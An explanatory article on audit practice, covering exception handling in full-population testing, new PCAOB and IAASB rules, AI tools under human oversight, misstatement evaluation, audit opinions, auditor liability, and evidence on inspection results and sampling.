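A hundredfold increase in misstated invoices less than triples the number of exceptions. An auditor who sees 20,000 exceptions every year and assumes they are the usual false alarms could easily overlook a tenfold increase in misstated invoices.

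The auditor can reduce the workload by loosening the rule, for example by ignoring differences of $1 or less. But then every invoice with the $1 programming fault would pass. To guard against this, the software can add up the differences it ignores, since a total of $4m would be hard to miss.

The 400 misstated invoices that the match did not flag are a more awkward problem, because they make up only about one in 10,000 of the unflagged invoices. A random sample of 800 unflagged invoices would have only an 8% chance of including any, so the auditor cannot verify the 90% detection rate with a sample of ordinary size. Audit firms can test their software on data in which they have planted errors. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), an official worked example, describes an imaginary firm that tests its tool on a mixture of real and synthetic data. But planted errors tend to be the kinds that somebody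 at the firm thought of, and a clever fraud may not resemble them.

### Investigating, grouping and sampling

Under the new American rules, auditors who identify exceptions in a test of details must determine whether these, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. Commenters asked whether auditors had to examine every exception or could take a sample. The PCAOB left the choice to the auditor, as long as the evidence is sufficient for the purpose of the test.

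Auditors can sometimes explain many exceptions at once. In one of the PCAOB's examples, customers' payments differ from their invoices because exchange rates moved, the contracts allow for this, and the company accounted for the differences properly. If 15,000 of the 23,580 exceptions fit this description, the auditor could check the contracts and the accounting, have software recalculate the payments at published exchange rates, and clear the whole group. Clearing unrelated exceptions as a group would not be appropriate.

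That leaves 8,580 exceptions, which include all 3,600 real misstatements. Suppose the auditor examines 100 of them at random and finds that 42 are overstated, by $150 on average. The projected misstatement is:

**42% × 8,580 × $150 ≈ $540,000**

The auditor again faces sampling risk, but it now concerns 8,580 invoices instead of 4 million. If the sample happened to contain unusually few misstatements, the true share might be as high as 51%, which would raise the estimate to about $650,000. Both estimates are well below the $3m tolerable misstatement but too large to treat as clearly trivial.

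If an auditor uses software to pick out specific items, such as invoices with exceptions, and tests only those, the PCAOB requires the auditor to decide whether the remaining items could reasonably contain a material misstatement. If they could, the auditor has to test them too.

### Can auditors "unsee" exceptions?

An auditor facing 23,580 exceptions may want to abandon the match and draw the usual sample of 800 invoices instead. Some audit regulators thought that non-binding guidance from the IAASB allowed this. The IAASB's *Technology Position Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) records their objection that auditors cannot "unsee" what they have seen. The regulators feared that auditors would ignore a very large number of exceptions just because a traditional sample was more efficient.

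The example supports the regulators. If misstated invoices make up 0.1% of the company's sales, a sample of 800 has a 45% chance of including none of them. An auditor who replaced a list containing 3,600 misstatements with such a sample could therefore find no errors. The auditor would still be right to conclude that sales were not overstated by $3m, since 4,000 invoices averaging $200 come to only $800,000. But the auditor would have discarded evidence of a weak control or a fraud that might also affect other accounts.

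Auditors sometimes have a good reason to abandon a test. If the software flagged a million invoices because it compared the wrong date column, the exceptions come from a fault in the test and are not evidence about the company. The auditor can then correct the test or use another method, but has to establish the cause first. A large number of exceptions is not enough to show that the test was faulty. The IAASB assigned the issue to the project that produced its draft revision of ISA 330.

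### New American rules, and a dispute about altered files

The PCAOB's amendments change two standards, AS 1105 on audit evidence and AS 2301 on how auditors respond to risks. According to the PCAOB, they apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For calendar-year companies, the first audits under the new rules are those of 2026 financial statements.

The PCAOB's amendments do not require auditors to use software. An investor group asked the PCAOB to consider requiring certain tools that investment managers use to analyse accounts, but the board considered this outside the project's scope.

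When a risk is significant, American auditors must perform tests of details and cannot rely on analytical procedures alone. Because firms often call their software tests "data analytics", some auditors wondered whether these could count as tests of details. As part of the rewriting, the board clarified that a test of details applies suitable procedures to each item the auditor selects from an account. Matching each invoice with its delivery can therefore qualify, but comparing total sales with total shipments cannot.

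Some tools are harder to classify, such as one that predicts the amount of every invoice but compares only the total with the accounts. Several commenters wanted the board to focus on the quality of the evidence instead of these categories. The board kept the categories, partly because it had found no example, in its research or in the comments, of an analytical procedure that alone provided enough evidence about a significant risk.

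Auditors may use one analysis for several purposes, provided it achieves each one. For example, matching purchase orders to suppliers' invoices and payments could test whether the company's expenses are genuine and show how much the company paid to new suppliers, which may point to a new risk.

The accounting profession asked to delay only one part of the amendments, paragraph .10A of AS 1105. It covers information that a company received from outsiders and passed to the auditor electronically, such as shipping documents and records of cash receipts. The company may have altered these files, even though they can look like independent evidence. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test either the information for changes or the controls over it.

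In the example, a file of customers' payments could be excellent evidence that sales were genuine, because a fictitious customer does not normally pay. But if the sales manager could edit the file after the bank sent it, the manager could add a matching payment for every invented sale.

The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents American auditors of public companies, asked the PCAOB in July 2025 to postpone the paragraph by a year. It argued that the rule was too unclear to implement and that complying with some readings of it would add significant costs without a matching benefit. The SEC had encouraged the PCAOB to issue guidance when it approved the amendments in August 2024, but eleven months later the board had issued none. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, had warned that the standard "could be very expensive".

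The PCAOB kept the original date but softened the rule in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). It will not treat the absence of separate testing as a breach if the auditor concludes that there is no more than a remote possibility that changes made the information unreliable. The auditor draws this conclusion from the assessed risks, the importance of the information and the results of other work. The PCAOB (2025) then published staff guidance with examples on 1 October.

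The compromise saves auditors from testing routine files that have little bearing on their conclusions. But an auditor who wrongly trusts a manager will probably also think tampering very unlikely. For an important file, the auditor can often avoid this problem by getting a copy directly from the bank.

### AI tools and agents

Fixed rules find only the patterns that somebody has specified. *Machine learning* is software that derives patterns from data. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), based mainly on evidence from 2024, found that the six largest British audit firms were starting to use it to look for unusual items among all of a company's journal entries or sales. At that time, the firms used generative AI only in tools such as chatbots that assisted audit teams.

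The worked example in the FRC's *AI in audit* describes two models a firm might use to screen journal entries. One uses statistical techniques to find entries that are unusual compared with the rest. The other is a neural network that learns patterns from the company's current and past entries, then flags entries that depart from them.

Either model can miss an error that employees repeat all year, such as posting entries to the wrong accounts, because those entries are not unusual. The imaginary firm therefore combines the model with fixed rules, including one that flags combinations of accounts its experts consider odd. It gives each rule and the model's score a weight, and auditors must follow up any entry whose total exceeds a threshold. An entry that breaks one rule and looks only slightly unusual may fall below the threshold. In most cases the new tool flags about as many entries as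 the firm's old method, or fewer.

The firm also wants the tool to show which features of an entry made it look unusual, and the FRC gives an example of why this helps. The model flags several entries because their amounts are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The auditors find that the amounts are correct, so they suspect the other entries with the same description, which the model had treated as normal. They investigate and find that the descriptions are wrong but the transactions are genuine. If they had only cleared the flagged entries one by one, they would not have looked at the others.

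By 2026, firms had moved on to more advanced tools. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists current and potential uses of AI, including matching documents to sampled items and reviewing contracts. It also lists *agents*, AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy, which can automate certain audit procedures. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026), based on meetings around the world with 243 participants, reports that firms are developing AI tools to detect anomalies and test individual transactions. Participants expected agents eventually to coordinate whole audits, but regarded human oversight as non-negotiable.

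The amount of oversight can vary. In another hypothetical example from the FRC, an audit firm uses a language model to search all of a company's contracts for terms that make revenue easy to misstate, such as refunds or contingent payments. The software calculates a risk score for each contract, and auditors test those above a threshold. Auditors also consider whether the results fit what they know about the company, and the model refers uncertain cases to them, but they don't check how it classified every contract. Otherwise the firm relies on its earlier tests of the tool.

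Those tests have to show how often the model misses a risky contract, because the auditors may never read the contracts it scores as safe. The error rate in the contracts they do test is a poor guide to the error rate in the rest, since those contracts were selected for being risky. If auditors find errors in 10% of the high-scoring contracts, they cannot assume, as they could with a random sample, that the same share of all contracts is wrong.

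Auditors remain legally and professionally responsible when they use software. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the human auditor is always accountable.

The IAASB published the first of four guides on managing the quality of AI tools on 11 November 2026, according to ISCA, the Singapore accountancy body. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* describes the guide as covering what an AI tool is, its life cycle, the responsibilities of firms and audit teams, and how to assess the risks. The guide adds no new requirements. The IAASB plans to publish guides in the first half of 2027 on approving tools and using them in audits. The last guide, on monitoring tools after firms deploy them, should follow in July or August.

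### Do the tools improve audits?

The largest gap the FRC found at the big firms was also in monitoring. None of the six formally measured how its automated tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used their more popular tools, usually so that they could manage software licences. The FRC encouraged them to develop measures that would show whether each tool helped.

The evidence from inspections is mixed. According to the IAASB, regulators have begun to describe cases in which technology improved an audit, but they also find that auditors do not consistently check whether a tool's input data is reliable, whether the tool works as designed, or whether its results serve the purpose of the test. The PCAOB has found that some American auditors failed to evaluate company data and exceptions properly. These findings show that auditors sometimes misuse the tools, but they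 do not show whether audits that use them detect more misstatements overall.

Audit teams often run a new AI tool alongside the full traditional procedure before the firm approves it, according to the FRC. Firms could collect better evidence from these trials by recording which misstatements each method found and comparing the results. This would not reveal misstatements that both methods missed.

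The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of faulty output from an AI tool if the audit risk still ends up lower than with the alternatives. Suppose a traditional sample has a 5% risk of missing a material misstatement, and an AI test has a 1% risk when it works properly but a 100% risk when it has an unnoticed fault. The AI test is then safer only if the chance of such a fault is below about 4%. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but a firm that does not measure its tools' performance has little basis for estimating that chance.

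### Will readers expect more from an audit?

The IAASB's catalogue also raises the possibility that better tools will change what people expect reasonable assurance to mean. An audit has the same objective whatever methods the auditor uses, but if software can provide more persuasive evidence at an affordable cost, investors and regulators may expect auditors to use it and to miss less. Some stakeholders want the IAASB to monitor these expectations and consider whether they affect key concepts in its standards. In May 2025 the board gave the question low priority and planned to consult academics and others before going further.

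There is a good argument that readers should now expect auditors to catch more misstatements of some kinds. The PCAOB's case for sampling depends partly on the cost and time of examining all the data, and software has made comparing records much cheaper. An auditor who misses thousands of duplicate invoices that a simple match would have found has a weaker excuse than one who worked from paper ledgers. Software has done less to reduce the cost of explaining exceptions or getting evidence from outside the company, so readers have less reason to expect auditors to catch a fraud in which all the records agree.

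Readers also have little information to help them adjust their expectations, because the standard American report uses the phrase "on a test basis" whether the auditor tested 800 invoices or all 4 million.

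## From test results to a signed opinion

By the end of an audit, the auditor has results from many tests, each about one account, and has to turn them into one opinion on the financial statements as a whole. The auditor first lists every misstatement found, apart from the clearly trivial ones. British auditors follow the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), the UK edition of ISA 450, and American auditors follow the PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010).

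Suppose the auditor of the example company planned the larger sample of 1,030 invoices, found the same two errors in it, and concluded that sales were not overstated by as much as $3m. Other tests turned up two more problems:

| Misstatement | Kind | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' bills left off the books | Factual | $1.0m too high |
| Too little set aside for customers who will not pay | Judgmental | $1.2m too high |
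| Overstated invoices, projected from the sample | Projected | $0.4m too high |
| **Total** | | **$2.6m too high** |

The FRC suggests labelling misstatements as factual, judgmental or projected. A *factual* misstatement leaves no room for doubt, as when the company received bills and did not record them. A *judgmental* one comes from a management judgement that the auditor considers unreasonable. The PCAOB requires auditors to list the *projected* misstatement of $0.4m, not just the $130 of errors in the sample.

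The company set aside $5.8m for unpaid debts, while the auditor's evidence supports anything from $7m to $9m. Under the PCAOB's rule, the misstatement is the $1.2m difference between $5.8m and the nearest reasonable figure, $7m, even if the auditor thinks $8m is the most likely. If the company had set aside $7m, there would ordinarily be no misstatement.

Managers could exploit this rule. If they make five estimates and each time choose a reasonable figure that gives $1m more profit than the best-supported one, profit rises by $5m and nothing goes on the list. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to look at the estimates together for signs of bias. If they find bias, they must consider whether its effect, combined with the uncorrected misstatements, is material. They also watch for estimates that have moved from one end of the reasonable range last year to the other end this year, since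 managers may be using the change to smooth profit.

### Asking for corrections

The auditor reports the list to managers and, under ISA 450, must ask them to correct everything on it, including amounts that are not material. Small uncorrected errors can accumulate. If the company leaves out a debt that grows by $1.5m a year, each year's profit is wrong by only $1.5m, but after three years the balance sheet is wrong by $4.5m.

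The company can easily correct the first item by recording the bills. The projected $0.4m is harder to correct because nobody knows which unsampled invoices are wrong. The auditor can ask managers to search for them and work out the actual error, but must then check the managers' work.

Managers sometimes refuse to correct errors the auditor has found. They may disagree about an estimate, or their bonus may depend on the year's profit. The auditor has to find out their reasons and take them into account. The PCAOB gives two warning signs. One is selective correction, such as fixing the errors that held profit down and leaving those that inflated it. The other is when managers produce new entries that offset the errors the auditor found. For example, the auditor reports that profit is $2.2m too high, and managers then produce $2m of entries that raise it. The auditor has to ask why nobody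 found those entries earlier.

Under the FRC's standard, the auditor takes the uncorrected items to the board and asks again for them to be corrected. Managers must also sign a statement that they believe the remaining misstatements are immaterial, with a list of them attached. They may add that they don't accept some items as misstatements. The auditor must still decide independently whether the misstatements are material.

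### Why $2.6m can be too close to $4m

The company's profit did come to about $80m, so the $4m threshold stands, and $2.6m is well below it. None of the items hides a loss, breaks a loan agreement or has any other feature that would make a small error material.

The direction of the errors matters too. All three inflate profit, so their effects add up. If the company had overstated both sales and expenses by $5m, profit would be right, but the FRC would still regard the accounts as materially misstated because the sales figure would be wrong.

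The list contains only what the auditor found or estimated. Another $1.4m of undetected misstatement would bring the total to $4m, and the sample could have missed that much. If another $1.4m of the company's sales were entirely fictitious, 1,030 randomly selected dollars would include none of it about 16% of the time.

The upper misstatement limit leads to the same worry. At 95% confidence, the sample ruled out only overstatements of sales above $2.99m. Adding the missing bills and the shortfall for unpaid debts gives:

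**$2.99m + $1.0m + $1.2m ≈ $5.2m**

This is well above materiality, even though the sales sample passed and the listed errors come to only $2.6m. It also leaves out anything the auditor missed in other accounts.

Both standards warn auditors about this problem when the accumulated misstatements "approach" materiality, but neither defines the word, and competent auditors could disagree about whether $2.6m approaches $4m. An auditor who decides the risk is too high can test more or have managers correct the accounts. If the company records the bills and sets aside another $1.2m, only the projected $0.4m remains on the list. Sales could still be overstated by up to $2.99m, but that leaves about $1m for undetected errors elsewhere, the allowance the auditor created by setting performance materiality at $3m.

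More testing is the expensive option. To bring the $5.2m below $4m without any corrections, the auditor would have needed to sample more than 1,700 invoices from the start, even if the extra invoices contained no errors.

### When the opinion cannot be clean

IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, published by South Africa's audit regulator, contains the international rules on modified opinions. The auditor's choice among them depends on the type of problem and on whether its effects are *pervasive*:

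| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **The accounts are misstated** | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| **The auditor lacks evidence** | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, involve a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern a note without which readers could not understand the accounts.

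If the example company refused to correct a $6m overstatement of its inventory, the auditor would probably give a *qualified opinion*, stating that the accounts are fair "except for" the inventory and giving the amount of the error. If the company instead left a large subsidiary with heavy debts out of the accounts, almost every figure would be wrong, and the auditor would give an *adverse opinion*, stating that the accounts are not fair.

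Missing evidence can also lead to a qualified opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) gives the example of an auditor who cannot obtain audited accounts for a foreign business in which the company has invested. If a cyberattack had destroyed all the company's sales records and no other evidence existed, the auditor would issue a *disclaimer*, which gives no opinion. Losing one source of evidence does not justify a modified opinion if the auditor can get the necessary evidence elsewhere. The failed sample of 800 invoices would not justify one either, as long as the auditor could still investigate further.

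The PCAOB requires a qualified opinion to contain "except" or "exception", because it considers phrases such as "subject to" too weak. The exception must also refer to the possible effect on the accounts, not just to the test the auditor could not perform. IRBA does not let an auditor who has given an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole soften it with a clean opinion on, say, the cash balance in the same report.

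Managers may withhold the evidence. Under the international standard, the auditor asks them to stop, goes to the board if they refuse, and looks for another way to test the account. If no other way works and the possible misstatement is both material and pervasive, the auditor must resign where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

The SEC generally does not accept annual filings with a qualified or adverse audit opinion, so investors in American listed companies seldom see one. A company facing such an opinion has a strong reason to correct its accounts, which gives the auditor considerable bargaining power over a material error but much less over the $2.6m.

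### Who answers for the opinion

The *engagement partner* is the person in the audit firm responsible for the audit and its report. Under AS 1000, the PCAOB expects this partner to supervise the team, make sure the planning and testing provide reasonable assurance, and determine that sufficient evidence supports the important judgements. In the example, the partner would have to defend the decision on whether to accept the $2.6m.

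A second senior auditor then reviews the work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the audit firm cannot let the company use the report until this *engagement quality reviewer* approves it. The reviewer must have the competence to lead the audit and must not have been its engagement partner in either of the previous two years. The review covers the most important judgements, including the choice of materiality and the treatment of uncorrected misstatements.

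The reviewer talks to the team and reads its documents, but does not redo the audit. To approve the report, the reviewer need only be unaware, after a careful review, of any significant deficiency, such as missing evidence or an inappropriate opinion. This is closer to the limited assurance of a half-yearly review than to the reasonable assurance of an audit. The engagement partner remains responsible whatever the reviewer decides, which should discourage partners from relying on the reviewer to catch their mistakes. Doing so would be unwise anyway, since Compliance Week's *PCAOB: Auditors 'falling short' on engagement quality reviews* reported that the board had criticised 42% of the firms it inspected in 2022 over these reviews.

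The opinion belongs to the firm, which chooses the partner, sets the testing methods and pays everyone involved. The PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024) sets out the system a firm needs to do consistent work across all its audits. Regulators inspect a selection of audits afterwards rather than approving opinions in advance, and they can punish firms and individuals. According to the SEC's notice on AS 1000, the PCAOB cut the time for assembling the final audit file from 45 days to 14 to help inspectors start sooner and give auditors less opportunity to alter their files improperly.

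### What the auditor is liable for

To win damages, investors or lenders generally have to show that the auditor was careless or dishonest, not just that the accounts contained an error. An auditor has a good defence if a properly designed sample happened to miss a fraud, but not if they noticed altered documents and did nothing.

Judges have also limited who can sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on a clean audit of a rubber importer that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a single oversight could otherwise expose auditors to unlimited claims from people they had never heard of. But the court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim, and held that a jury could infer fraud if the auditors had certified the accounts without genuinely believing in them.

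The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, took the company over, and alleged that its audited accounts should have reported a loss instead of a £1.3m profit. The judges decided that the auditors owed a duty to the company and to its shareholders as a body, so that the shareholders could supervise the managers. The auditors owed no duty to an individual investor who used the accounts to decide whether to buy shares, even one who already owned some.

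These decisions fit poorly with the idea of the auditor as a public watchdog, since an investor who loses money because of a careless audit often cannot recover it from the auditor. The courts worried that the losses of everyone who read the accounts could be many times the audit fee, and that auditors who faced all those claims might charge far more or refuse risky companies.

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 is much tougher on auditors, but it covers only securities registered for sale to the public. If the audited accounts in the registration document contain a material misstatement, buyers of those securities can sue the auditor without proving carelessness, and usually without proving that they relied on the accounts. The auditor must then prove that, after a reasonable investigation, it had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts were right. For ordinary annual reports,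 investors more often sue under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The Supreme Court decided in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence is not enough for such a claim.

The firm usually pays any damages, but regulators can also punish the partner. In May 2024, the SEC charged the American firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. According to the SEC, staff copied the working papers of earlier audits and changed the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place, as well as approvals by Borgers and a second reviewer who had not reviewed the work. To settle, Borgers agreed to pay $2m and the firm $12m, and both accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC.

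### Whose name is on the report

In Britain, the engagement partner, whom the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) calls the *senior statutory auditor*, must sign the report in their own name on behalf of the firm. The law previously required only the firm's name. Official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* explain that Parliament made the change to implement a European directive. Under the current EU audit directive (European Union, 2026), when a firm carries out the audit, at least the individual auditor responsible must still sign on the firm's behalf.

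A British company can leave its auditors' names out of the published report if it reasonably believes that publishing them would create a serious risk of violence or intimidation, but it must give them to the government. The European Union lets member states keep auditors' signatures from the public in similar cases, as long as the regulator knows who signed.

In Britain, signing an audit opinion makes a partner more accountable, but under the *Companies Act 2006*, neither signing nor being named exposes them to a civil claim they would not otherwise face. A regulator can still hold the partner responsible for poor work.

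American audit reports carry the firm's signature. Since 2017, firms have also had to name the engagement partner on Form AP, which they file with the PCAOB, normally within 35 days of the report's first appearance in an SEC filing. Anyone can search the forms online. The PCAOB had earlier considered requiring partners to sign the report, and then proposed naming them in it. Audit firms objected that partners named in a company's registration document might become personally liable under Section 11. The separate form addressed most of that objection and still made the name public, although an investor who reads only the annual report may not see it.

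### Does naming the partner improve the audit?

A partner who signs personally has more reputation at stake, so they might insist on more testing or refuse to let the $2.6m go uncorrected. Investors could also check the partner's record. But the company, the firm and the regulator already know who the partner is, so publishing the name may not add much pressure.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Britain, where Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared audits before and after partners began signing the reports (*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, 2013). After the change, companies showed fewer signs of managing their profits, and auditors gave more qualified opinions. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that partners did more work or charged for the extra risk.

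The rule, however, took effect for financial years beginning in April 2008, as the financial crisis was getting worse, and the crisis alone may have made auditors and managers more cautious. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Allen Blay and colleagues, 2014) found no evidence that audit quality improved in the Netherlands, which began requiring partner signatures before the crisis.

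American results look more like the Dutch ones. In *What's in a Name?*, Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and colleagues (2019) compared companies whose auditors had just begun naming partners on Form AP with several groups that the rule did not yet affect. They found little evidence that the rule changed audit quality or fees. Because they studied naming rather than signing, their results do not rule out an effect from a personal signature on the report.

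These researchers all had to rely on indirect measures of audit quality, such as unusual accounting adjustments, because nobody can count the misstatements that auditors failed to find. Such measures could miss a modest improvement. Still, letting the public know who was responsible is a stronger argument for personal signatures than any evidence that partners audit better when they sign.

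## How often the assurance holds

Nobody publishes a failure rate for audit opinions. Regulators and researchers instead count accounts that companies later had to correct, audits in which inspectors found too little evidence, and frauds that auditors uncovered. These counts are easy to confuse. The accounts may be correct even if the auditor signed without enough evidence, and a careful auditor can still be deceived by a good forgery.

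### Accounts that companies later corrected

A company that finds an error in its published accounts may have to *restate* them, which means issuing corrected figures. In the United States, a company making a "Big R" restatement tells the SEC that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts. In a "little r" restatement, the error was not material to the earlier years, and the company corrects the old figures the next time it reports.

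About 3% of companies announced a Big R restatement each year between 2005 and 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025). Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*, which counts both Big R and little r restatements, lists 391 for 2025, down from 477 in 2024 and the second-lowest total in 20 years.

Restatement counts depend on regulators as well as on errors. Special purpose acquisition companies are shells that raise money to buy another business. In 2021, they filed more than 1,000 restatements after SEC staff issued a statement on how to account for the warrants these companies sell to investors. In 2025, they filed 13. The PCAOB's 3% figure generally excludes restatements caused by that statement.

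The 3% restatement rate does not measure the share of audit opinions that were wrong, because one restatement may correct several years of accounts, each with its own clean opinion, or only some unaudited quarterly figures. It also excludes undetected errors.

Restatements that follow a change of auditor are weak evidence that such errors exist. In the PCAOB's data, 29% of Big R restatements followed a change of auditor within the previous year, although only 11% of companies change auditor in a typical year. Taken at face value, these averages imply that about 8% of companies with a new auditor restated, against 2.4% of the rest. New auditors may be finding mistakes that their predecessors missed or accepted. But companies with troubled accounts may also be more likely to lose their auditor, and the averages fit either explanation.

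### Audits without enough evidence

PCAOB inspectors read the files of completed audits. Their most serious finding, a *Part I.A deficiency*, means that the firm signed without enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, on the company's controls over financial reporting, or on both. The latest results for the six largest American firms, which Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, compared with earlier years, are much better than before:

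| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the Big Four firms and found about 20 of the 256 deficient, or 8%. It chose most of the audits by risk and only some at random, so the 8% is not an estimate for all the audits these firms perform. The rate was higher across all inspected firms, at 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Among auditors of brokerage firms, it was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

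In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts the Big Four's 8% rate. If the firms had kept improving at their earlier pace, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. He calculates that random variation would produce a fall as large as the one from 20% to 8% only about once in 14,000 times. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and a large law firm was advising auditors that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings. The four firms' reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

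The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it cannot show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient or the selected files were easier. EY credits a $1bn investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 before it fell. That is some reason for caution, because audit quality probably did not worsen and then improve that much in five years.

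British results lend the firms some support because they come from a different regulator. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 inspections. The FRC graded 79% of the audits as good or needing only limited improvements, the same share as the year before. Three audits needed significant improvements, down from ten. Each Big Four firm received one of the two better grades on at least 89% of its inspected audits, for the second year running. The share was 50% for BDO and 46% for firms outside the largest six, although the FRC inspected only 13 of those smaller firms' audits. The British and American percentages are not comparable, because the regulators grade on different scales.

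The FRC also chooses files largely by risk, but this year it added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality. Auditors therefore cannot assume that risk-based selection makes audit quality look worse than it is, though a small sample could easily miss a modest difference.

Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a 2025 survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions. Inspection findings had generally declined since 2014, but the number of listed-company audits with at least one finding had risen since 2022.

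The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were misstated. An audit with no deficiency can also end in a wrong opinion. Many of the faults have little to do with sampling. The FRC found problems in 49% of the inspections that covered *impairment* (whether assets are still worth their recorded value), compared with 24% for revenue. Auditors most often failed to challenge managers' assumptions about the future, and a larger sample of invoices would not have helped them.

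### How auditors sample in practice

Auditors can also gather too little evidence by sampling badly. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) asked sampling experts at the Big Four and two other international firms about their sampling rules. Sample sizes based on the firms' figures ranged from 22 to 59 items for tests of controls. Most samples for tests of details contained 10 to 100 items.

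Those are far fewer than the 800 invoices in the running example, mainly because auditors also count evidence from other sources. One of the firms accepted a confidence level of 30% if inherent and control risk were low and analytical procedures were effective. At 30%, the example company's auditor would need only about 95 invoices, and the sample would miss a $3m misstatement 70% of the time.

When the FRC reviewed sampling at seven British firms, it entered the same case into each firm's sample-size calculator: a population of £31.5m, a performance materiality of £1.2m, a significant risk and no other evidence. The calculators gave sample sizes from 71 to 79 items. The formula for monetary unit sampling gives 79 at 95% confidence, so the firms agree on the mathematics when the sample is the only source of evidence.

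Auditors have more trouble deciding how much the other evidence is worth. The FRC found several audits in which the team had overestimated it and tested too few items, and two in which the team had tested more than necessary. The FRC's simplified illustration of the firms' approach shows how this can happen. An auditor who needs 90% confidence gets 60% from controls and 30% from the sample, and adds them. The audit risk model multiplies the risks instead. The controls miss 40% of misstatements and the sample misses 70% of those, which leaves a risk of 28% and a confidence of 72%. Adding gives the right answer only if the sample is unusually good at catching what the controls miss. In the £31.5m case, multiplying gives a sample of about 36 items, and adding gives 9.

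The way auditors select items is another weakness. Auditors reported in *Sampling practices of auditors in public accounting, industry, and government* (Hall, 2002) that most of their sampling was non-statistical. By 2015, four of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed emphasised statistical methods for tests of details, but all six still allowed haphazard selection, and only three required a larger sample to compensate. Thomas Hall and others had shown in 2012 that the properties of a list bias which items people pick from it. If such bias made auditors half as likely to pick a fictitious sale as a genuine one of the same size, a sample of 800 would miss $3m of fictitious sales 22% of the time instead of 5%. The FRC found that some teams had recorded haphazard selection as random. All seven firms agreed to consider making random selection the clear preference in their guidance.

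The experts told Christensen and colleagues that auditors struggled most with handling the errors they found. Teams sometimes failed to project an error because it looked small, without realising that the projection plus sampling risk could be material. One firm never let its teams dismiss an error as an anomaly. Another said its teams dismissed errors this way in less than half of their samples and didn't have to consult anyone. That is hard to reconcile with the international standard, which describes anomalies as extremely rare.

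A research review by Elder and others also found that auditors sometimes failed to project errors, and that they may underestimate risk in order to test less. *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling* (Durney, Elder and Glover, 2014) provides the most detailed field evidence, which is more reassuring. It examined 160 samples from one large firm, drawn after the American reforms of 2002, and found that errors were smaller and rarer than in earlier research, samples were larger, and auditors evaluated errors better. It concluded that the older criticisms may not matter much for most samples. That seems fair for routine work, since an auditor who finds no errors has nothing to project. It is less reassuring for the occasional population with a serious problem, where auditors need to project errors but have had little practice.

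### Frauds that auditors caught

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds that people committed against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips, mostly from employees, exposed 43% of them. External auditors discovered no more than 3%, although 83% of the victims had their accounts audited.

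Most of these frauds were smaller than the misstatements an audit is designed to find, so auditors do not necessarily miss 97% of the frauds they ought to catch. The median loss was $104,000, and three-quarters of the cases cost $600,000 or less, while the auditor in the running example designs tests to find misstatements of $3m. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements. Theft can also leave the profit figure correct. If an employee steals $100,000 through invoices from a fake supplier, the company records an expense under a false description, but it really has lost the money.

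Auditors also have a weak record on larger frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds in large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators mattered more in exposing them than auditors, investors or the SEC.

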